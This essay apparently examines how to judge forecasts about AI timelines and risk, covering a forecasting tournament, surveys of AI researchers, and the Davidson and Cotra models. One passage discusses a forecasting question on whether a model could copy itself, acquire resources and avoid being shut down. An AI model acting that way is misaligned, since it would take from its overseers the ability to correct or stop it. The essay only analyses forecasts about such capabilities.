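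If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in favour of the AI experts. If he doesn't, it will be 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, in favour of the superforecasters. The question can therefore add much more to the experts' credibility than to the superforecasters'. However, the 9% comes from only five people. The median for all the experts who answered, between 12 and 15 of them, was 3%, which would reduce the 9 to 1 ratio to 3 to 1. The outcome also depends on the judgment and public statements of one man, who might hold back for reasons that have little to do with AI's capabilities.

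These numbers may not have been the participants' settled beliefs. From November 2022 to February 2023, the organisers ran a follow-up survey with no rewards for accuracy and no discussion. The median superforecaster in that survey gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Yet superforecasters had earlier given about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. The definitions might explain the difference, if superforecasters expected Bostrom to apply a lower standard.

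Definitions can't explain another inconsistency. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. It asked for the chance of such growth by 2070 and, elsewhere, by 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. But the superforecasters' medians were 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, the experts' were 16% and 10%, and those of the AI experts alone were 15% and 5%.

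Researchers can find errors of this kind without waiting for an outcome. These errors suggest that the wording of a question can change a stated prior by a factor of two or three, as large as some of the gaps between the groups. For very small probabilities, the answer format may matter far more. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, people in a parallel survey of the public who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the Institute's employees replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, but the tournament didn't test this.

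### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about risk

The groups disagreed most about the risk AI poses to humanity. The AI experts' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups gave nearly the same tiny probability for natural causes such as asteroids, where there are base rates.

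If humanity reaches 2100 without an extinction caused by AI, that outcome will barely favour the sceptics. Its probability is 0.9962 under a forecast of 0.38% and 0.97 under a forecast of 3%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1. If there is an extinction, no one will be left to score the forecasts. A link between near-term accuracy and views on long-term risk would have given indirect evidence about which long-term forecasts to trust.

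The Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

The test could have missed a weak correlation. With 169 people, a correlation has to be around 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level. Luck in the accuracy scores also lowers the measured correlation. If half of the variation in scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as about 0.21, and more luck would lower it further. Only a handful of the resolved questions were about AI, so the test mostly compared beliefs about AI risk with skill at forecasting other things.

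But there is also reason to think the link really is weak. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If worried and unworried people make similar forecasts about events by 2025, they will get similar scores on them, whoever is right about 2100.

Different timelines explain only a small part of the disagreement about risk. When the follow-up survey asked people to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (These figures cover only people who answered the survey, so they differ from those above.) The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and still six times with it.

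### Looking for questions that would change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a follow-up study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find near-term questions on which the two sides' views of the risk depended. The Institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, referred by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

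At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. For each one, they forecast the answer and stated what they would believe about the risk after a yes and after a no. Their responses show how far apart the two sides expect to be once the answer is known. One of the best cruxes would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by an average of 1.2 points, or about 5%.

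That crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that a yes would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%. A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of those she expects to hold later, so a no can lower the sceptics' estimate only slightly:

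0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091%.

A yes would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they were 99% sure of a no, which would lower it to 0.091%. The concerned group would also become less worried after a no, because several more years would have passed without the danger becoming visible.

Progress on many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were poor cruxes. This fits the lack of correlation between near-term scores and long-term beliefs in the larger tournament, where the scored AI questions were mostly about benchmarks. The concerned group's best cruxes were often about research on keeping AI systems under control, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

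The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

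Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030, as does the tournament's next large batch. By then the near-term forecasts of both the sceptics and the concerned group will have scores. But the participants estimated that even one of the most informative answers would leave about 95% of the gap between the two groups.

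## Surveys of AI researchers: the same question asked in different ways

Only nine AI experts gave dates for advanced AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, asked thousands of AI researchers similar questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Nobody can score their dates for human-level AI yet. But AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different wordings of its questions, so readers can at least check whether the answers agree across wordings.

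AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading venues for AI research. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 352 (21%) responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. The 2023 survey, the largest, covered six venues and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses (15%), according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the December 2024 survey, whose results came out in 2026.

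The invitations didn't mention risk, to avoid giving worried researchers a special reason to take part. Researchers in industry were still 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

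The respondents each received $50 for about 16 minutes' work, regardless of how accurate their answers were, whereas the tournament's participants typically spent dozens of hours. AI Impacts' *FAQ* recommends treating the respondents' forecasts as rough estimates.

### From three answers to one curve

For each question about timing, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit these pairs with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers that climbs from 0% to 100%. They average all respondents' curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

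The year when the average curve reaches 50% is neither the median respondent's date nor the average of the respondents' dates. Suppose two respondents each assume a constant hazard rate, and their median dates are 10 and 100 years away. The average curve reaches 50% after 26 years, when the first respondent is at 83.5% and the second is at 16.5%. The curve is also wide, because it includes disagreement between respondents as well as each respondent's own uncertainty.

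Some of the later dates come from the curve fitting. Half the respondents gave probabilities only for fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. If someone answered 7%, 13% and 30% in 2023, the fitted curve has a median of 97 years, or 2120, though she gave no probability for any date after 2073. A gamma curve also has to approach 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that the event may never happen. When respondents wrote "never", Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces Tom Adamczewski's open-source code, which readers can use to try other curves or averages.

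### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

The other half of the respondents received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and said how many years it would take for the chance to reach each one. Grace and colleagues call this the *fixed-probabilities* format and the other one *fixed-years*. A person with a definite probability in mind for each year would give consistent answers in both formats. If she says the chance reaches 50% in 2040, she should also say 50% when asked about 2040.

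For human-level AI, the fixed-probabilities group reached 50% after 17 years (2040) and the fixed-years group after 34 (2057). Respondents were assigned at random, so the two groups are very unlikely to have held such different beliefs. The earlier surveys had shown a difference in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives the published median of 2047.

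Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, estimate that such framing shifts answers by 10 to 15 years. Here the difference was 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The format can't explain that movement, however, because both surveys used both formats. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

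### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also asks about human-level AI using two definitions. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labor* means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. In both cases, AI Impacts tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

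An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task. On most readings, machines that can do every task can therefore do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. It could come earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. For any date, then,

P(full automation by that date) ≥ P(HLMI by that date).

The 2023 answers put the two in the opposite order, with a median of 2116 for full automation, 69 years after the median of 2047 for HLMI. The aggregate forecast for full automation reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. A smooth curve through those two points gives full automation about a 16% chance by 2047, the year HLMI reaches 50%.

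If HLMI does imply full automation, these two probabilities are certain to score worse than they need to. Replace both with their average, 33%, and add up the Brier scores for the two questions on the 0-to-1 scale:

| What has happened by 2047 | Stating 50% and 16% | Stating 33% and 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.276 | 0.218 |
| Full automation only | 0.956 | 0.558 |
| Both | 0.956 | 0.898 |

The averaged forecasts score better in every possible case. On this reading, the researchers' answers fail a test of *coherence*, which checks whether a set of probabilities could all be right together. The tournament participants' answers about economic growth by 2070 and by 2100 failed it too. The test can be applied without knowing the outcome, and failing it shows that a forecast is bad. Passing it doesn't show that a forecast is good, since a researcher who gives 2116 for both events passes,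 and so does one who gives 2030 for both.

AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so no individual contradicted herself. The contradiction is between the averages of two random groups, and it disappears if the groups understood the questions differently.

Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but gave full automation only a 16% chance by then. One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question told them to assume that science continues without major disruption. For this to explain the whole gap, they would have to put the chance of such disruption at 68% or more, because full automation by 2047 must be at least as likely as HLMI arriving by 2047 with no disruption (16% ≥ 50% × P(no disruption)). Few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic.

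The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind that "every task" does not. (The most popular category for the last jobs was computer and mathematical work.)

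Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. Sarma and colleagues ignore it in a published report when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and researchers hurrying through a survey could probably make the same mistake.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the 2047 and 2116 medians. It is unlikely to be chance, since the gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in 2022. If the wording alone changes researchers' answers, their beliefs about the date are too unstable for either median to mean much. If researchers think the two questions ask about different events, 2116 is a forecast of a later one, perhaps the actual replacement of workers. In both cases, quoting only 2047 as what AI researchers expect makes their views seem more precise than they are.

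### Different people each time

These are the aggregate dates in the first three surveys, as Grace and colleagues recalculated them:

| Event and probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Each survey drew a new sample. The 2022 invitations went to a random half of the researchers who had published at two conferences, and the 2023 invitations went to researchers who had published at six. The change may therefore reflect differences between the samples as well as researchers updating on ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out between the surveys.

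As with Metaculus's medians, the change may partly reflect who answered. Suppose half of researchers have a median of 20 years and half have a median of 60, again with constant hazard rates. The aggregate reaches 50% after 33 years. If newcomers raise the first group's share to three quarters, the aggregate reaches 50% after 25 years. The typical respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, which means many could not have taken part in 2016.

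The extra venues don't explain the shift, because the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held very similar views to the rest. The field's membership also can't have changed completely in a year, so many researchers probably did change their minds. Separate anonymous samples can't show how much each researcher's views changed or whether the evidence justified it. The tests of updating in the geopolitical tournament tracked individuals, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also questions the same people repeatedly.

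The 48-year figure is also imprecise. Among respondents who used the fixed-probabilities format, Grace and colleagues estimate a shift of 38 years after trimming extreme answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 62. From 2016 to 2022, the median for full automation had moved 26 years later while the median for HLMI hardly moved, and it is hard to think of any AI news that should have had that effect. Only 97 people answered the full automation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, which means much of the movement may be noise.

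### Milestones, and the mathematics of 2026

The 2016 aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. HLMI had not arrived by the end of that year, but this was the likely outcome under a 10% forecast, so we can learn little about the forecasters from it. The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, which provide more forecasts to check. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks, with around 250 people answering for each. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

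For the 32 tasks that were also in the 2022 survey, the median dates moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. Oddly, the date for doing every task moved thirteen times as far as that average.

The 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching each of two milestones by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model, both without human help. Both milestones look on time or early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that by April 2026 AI agents had reached an 80% success rate on tasks that take people three hours, a level most forecasters had not expected until the end of the year. But nobody officially decides whether the surveys' milestones have been met, as Metaculus does for its questions.

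The largest known error is in mathematics. The task is to solve any one problem from a list of questions that mathematicians have long left open, for instance the Millennium Prize list, "without more input from humans". In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. In the December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median was about 2054.

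OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, less than two years after that survey. In October the company released 372 papers of results in mathematics and theoretical computer science (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The results surprised specialists too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had thought one of them, known as Quasi-Riemann, was "complete science fiction".

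AI Impacts' phrase "without more input from humans" affects whether some of these results count. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with internal Claude models. A joint proof like this may not meet AI Impacts' wording. It would clearly meet the wording in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, whose median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040. AI Impacts' wording rules out further human help with the task but not knowledge of the literature, so two of OpenAI's October solutions could still qualify even though the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a technique of his own in them.

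In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that people now say nobody ever doubted it would happen. The survey answers avoid this problem because they were recorded before the event and nobody can revise them.

It is harder to work out how badly the researchers did, because a median is only one point on a curve. A median of 2054, read as a yes-or-no forecast, means a 50% chance by 2054. The event has happened, so the Brier score is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the same as if the first solution had come in 2053. To penalise the forecast for being 28 years out, we need the probability it gave to the event happening in the first two years. A constant hazard rate with a median of 2054 gives about 4% by September 2026. If the aggregate's true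 figure was near that, the likelihood ratio would favour a forecaster who had said 20% over the aggregate by 5 to 1.

The same curve gives 7% by December 2027. That happens to be Todd's own forecast for that date, which he now calls "woefully off".

### When only the early successes are in

A single success that came decades early does not show that researchers are too cautious about AI in general. So soon after a survey, the results don't yet include the successes that will come later than predicted. Metaculus's record on date questions has the same gap.

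Suppose AI researchers forecast 40 milestones, giving each a constant hazard rate and a median of ten years, and are perfectly calibrated. After three years, 19% of the milestones should have happened, or seven or eight of the 40. Each of these will have come at least seven years before its median date. A journalist who lists only these milestones will wrongly conclude that the researchers' forecast dates were far too late.

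The fair check is to add up the probabilities that the curves gave to each of the 40 milestones happening by now, and compare the total with the number that have happened. If the total is 7.5 and 15 have happened, the forecasts were probably too slow, though this is less certain if one advance in AI produced most of the 15. A simpler check uses only the milestones whose median dates have passed, about half of which should have happened.

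The surveys make this hard because "feasible" depends on what a lab *could* do. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but if no lab has tried the task, the lack of a demonstration doesn't prove that it is infeasible. An assessor can therefore record successes with confidence but can rarely do the same for failures, which again makes the forecasts look too slow.

The mathematics result is stronger evidence than most early successes because the researchers themselves had expected this task to become feasible last when surveyed in 2023, so a critic could have chosen it as the test in advance. A success picked out afterwards is weaker evidence, since if 39 unrelated tasks each had a 4% chance of being feasible by now, there would be an 80% chance that at least one was. The result shows that the researchers badly underestimated AI in mathematics, but not that they did so for wiring a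 new house, which they expected to become feasible in 17 years.

Older predictions of human-level AI had the opposite bias. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, analysed 95 of them. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier ones that had already failed. Because human-level AI had not arrived when they wrote, a prediction could be shown to be too early but not yet too late.

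Most of the 95 predictions could not be given a Brier or log score because they stated a date without a probability. "Human-level AI by 2000" might have meant 51% or 99%, and if it meant 51%, the miss is little evidence of poor calibration. One could treat each date as certain and use the continuous ranked probability score, but only once human-level AI arrives, and the predictors often meant different things by that term.

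Later surveys asked for probabilities. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. If high-level machine intelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2075, the 90% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.81 on the 0-to-1 scale.

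## Davidson's semi-informative priors: a formal prior for the arrival of AGI

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave dates without showing how they reached them, so it is hard to say why a change of wording moved their answers by decades. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast in which readers can see and change every input. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956. Each year she learns only how much research and computing went into AI, and whether anybody has built AGI yet, meaning computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks how likely she should think it is that AGI arrives by a given year.

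She knows nothing about chess programs or chatbots, so her answer is a prior that she can later update using evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson mostly states it as the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020. He chose 2036 because Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had said in 2016 that he saw more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

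### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen on every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule then gives

chance of success in the next trial = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

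AI research is usually said to have begun with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of research without AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of sixteen more years without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

The same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so 50% is too high a starting probability, and Davidson argues that this still makes the rule's estimates too high 64 years later.

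One reader defended Laplace's rule by arguing that the Dartmouth researchers really were optimistic. In the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post announcing his work, Davidson agreed that this was a reason for a fairly high starting chance, but not one as high as 50%. He listed some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress, and even these took more than fifty years on average to reach their milestones.

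### A chosen first-trial probability

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first trial succeeds. She also chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, and how strongly to react to failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v).

The parameter v is called the number of *virtual successes*, because the forecaster reasons as if she had already seen v successes in v × N imaginary trials. A small v means she was very unsure how hard the task was, so failures change her mind quickly. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

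If she starts at 1/100 and sees fifty failures, her chance for the next year falls to 1/150 with v at 1. With v at 0.1 it falls to 1/600, which Davidson thinks is far too large a drop because fifty failures weren't very surprising. With v at 10 it falls only to 1/105. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

His central first-trial probability for a calendar year is 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/364, and the chance of failing in all of the next sixteen years is

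363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379.

The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379 = 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's table. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful illustrated guide, gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself. That would be 1/25, and would raise the chance by 2036 to about 15%.)

The 64 failures made little difference. Without them, the chance of success within sixteen years would have been 16/315, or 5.1%. In this framework, the long record of failure only rules out great optimism. It doesn't support the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have been failing to build it for so long. A forecaster gets a very low number only if she thought at the outset that AGI would probably take many centuries. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives 1.5% by 2036, and 1/100 gives 8.9%.

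Davidson bases his 1/300 on four comparisons, or *reference classes*. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and adjusts for the failures missing from the list. This suggests about a 25% chance of success in the first century, which is what 1/300 implies. He gives least weight to notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any year, according to AI Impacts. The other two comparisons are with past inventions that transformed work and society, and with the many ambitious technologies under development in 2020. Both set upper limits of around 1/100. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

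### Counting research or computing instead of years

A calendar year may be a poor choice of trial, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total research done so far, measured in researcher-years. Doubling the total from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then counts as much as doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000. This definition suits a field in which ideas get harder to find and nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI will take.

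He assumes that the 1/300 fits a field whose research grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year. At that rate, a year includes about two and a half times as many 1% increases as a year of 4.3% growth. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 159 years of 4.3% growth, and the next 16 count as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

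His third definition is a 1% increase in the most computing anybody has used to develop a single AI system. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computing fell by a factor of about 10¹¹, and spending on the largest system rose from a notional $1 to about $4.6 million for GPT-3. Together these changes doubled the computing used for the largest system about 59 times. To convert between research and computing, Davidson assumes that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of computing. He bases this on an OpenAI study in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years, while the total amount of research roughly doubled.

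At this rate, an ordinary year equals 0.3 doublings of computing, so the 59 doublings count as about 193 ordinary years. If the price of computing falls another hundredfold by 2036 and spending reaches $100 million, there will be eleven more doublings, or 37 ordinary years. The chance of AGI is then 37/(299 + 193 + 37), or 7%. If spending reaches $100 billion, Davidson gets 13%. He averages these results with others that use estimates of the computing done by brains and by evolution. Some of those count failures only from the time AI developers first used about as much computing as a human brain does in two weeks, which excludes most past failures. His central estimate with computing as the unit is 15%.

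### Averaging over several rules

Davidson doesn't know which rule is right, so he spreads his initial belief over several. In his central case he gives 30% each to rules based on calendar years, research and computing, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then reweights them by the probability each gave to there being no AGI by 2020. The calendar-year rule gave this outcome 82% and the research rule gave it 65%. If these two rules started with equal weights, the research rule would now have 44% of their combined weight.

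Keeping the weights fixed would be inconsistent. In one of Davidson's examples, Alex is 50% sure that a button can't make a sound and 50% sure that it makes one on half of all presses. If he never changes those weights, he gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, and so gives three presses a 58% chance of making at least one, even though he is at least 50% sure that they will make none.

Reweighting matters most when some rules are very optimistic. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 failures, the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed fixed. If a forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible, a less optimistic rule can raise her chance of AGI. Suppose she starts with 20% on impossibility and 80% on Laplace's rule, which has a first-trial probability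 of 1/2. Because that rule made early success very likely, she should by now be more than 90% sure that AGI is impossible, and her chance of AGI by 2036 is below 2%. If she replaces the 1/2 with 1/100, her chance rises to 6.3%.

Davidson's central mixture gives 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%. His cautious inputs give about 1% and his aggressive ones 18%. The central figure for AGI by 2100 is 20%.

### How little a quiet year reveals

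A few years without AGI is only a weak test of such a prior. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, for a median wait of 69 years, and another gives it 4%, for a median wait of 17. The probability of five years without AGI is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, for the first forecaster and 0.96⁵, or 81.5%, for the second. If those five years pass without AGI, the likelihood ratio is only 1.17 in the first forecaster's favor. A reader who thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the first a 54% probability of being right.

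At this pace, the evidence would reach 20 to 1 after about 97 years without AGI. If AGI arrived in the first year, that would favour the second forecaster by 4 to 1.

Davidson's own rules are even harder to tell apart. AGI as he defines it had not arrived by the end of 2025, so five years have passed since his cut-off date. These are the probabilities that the calendar-year rules gave to no AGI in each period:

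| First-trial probability | No AGI from 1957 to 2020 | No AGI from 2021 to 2025, given none before |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 92.9% |
| 1/100 | 60.7% | 97.0% |
| 1/300 | 82.4% | 98.6% |
| 1/1000 | 94.0% | 99.5% |

Over the last five years, the evidence favours 1/1000 over 1/100 by less than 1.03 to 1, and Laplace's rule does only slightly worse than the others. The earlier period favours 1/300 over Laplace's rule by more than 50 to 1. This is good evidence against Laplace's rule but weak evidence for Davidson's, because he chose 1/300 in 2021 and admits that knowing about the failure to build AGI may have influenced his preferred range.

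Davidson also calculates the chance of AGI by 2036 under his central mixture if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. It falls from 8.0% to 4.6%, mostly because only eleven years would remain.

### Cotra's prior over computing

A forecast built from measurable inputs can be proved wrong sooner. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, drafted the *biological anchors* model, or Bio Anchors. Her prior is a probability distribution over how much computing it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. It combines several guesses from biology. A low guess is the computing a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The highest is based on all the computing that animal nervous systems did during evolution, and its upper end reaches 10⁵². Others start from the size of the brain or the genome and vary how far ahead the AI would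 have to plan.

The model then projects how much computing a developer could afford each year. The chance of transformative AI by year t is the chance that

computing required ≤ spending × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms,

with everything on the right projected to year t. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared the results with Davidson's:

| Probability by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Median |
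|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |

The two models forecast slightly different events, but we can compare them if we treat these as the same event. If it hasn't happened by 2030, the likelihood ratio will favour Davidson's model by 0.94 to 0.92, or 1.02 to 1. If it has, the ratio will favour Cotra's by only 8 to 6. Although the models' medians are at least half a century apart, neither outcome would be strong evidence for one model over the other.

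Checking the inputs has been more informative. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, compares Cotra's projections with data up to 2025. She was close on spending and the price of computing, but she left out the growing length of training runs. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they actually became about three times as efficient each year. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 4,000.

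Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on the same image-recognition study that Davidson used, which found that the computing required halved every sixteen months, and assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found much slower progress on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, than on hard ones.

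According to Astral Codex Ten, effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, counting all the inputs together, against the 3.6-fold projected in Cotra's and Davidson's models. This Davidson model is a 2023 successor to Cotra's that simulates AI speeding up AI research, not his semi-informative prior. *Takeoff speeds update* puts the growth at about twelvefold, against about 2.5-fold in Davidson's 2023 model. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years to close at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's 2023 model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

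So a few years of data exposed an error that waiting for AGI might not have exposed for decades. But this input is still in dispute, even though it can be measured. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing level of ability fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. We can also learn little from the data about the part of Cotra's prior that matters most, the amount of computing AGI requires. Training runs have passed 10²⁴ operations without producing AGI, which counts against the lowest guess. The higher guesses remain untested, so the corrected date of 2030 still depends on them.

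Critics disagree about how much credit Cotra's model deserves. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that averaging guesses with no real connection to AI can't produce a good estimate, and he expected AGI sooner. Astral Codex Ten replies that the extreme guesses roughly cancel out, and that the most plausible one, a brain-sized system that plans hours or days ahead, gives nearly the same date on its own. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) counters that a method that produces absurd extremes gives little reason to trust its middle estimates. It adds that AI developers have made large gains by having models compute for longer when answering, which Cotra's model of training didn't cover, and concludes that Yudkowsky's forecast was much better than hers. That is premature as a judgement of their dates, since AGI hasn't arrived and Cotra's model gave it some chance of coming early.

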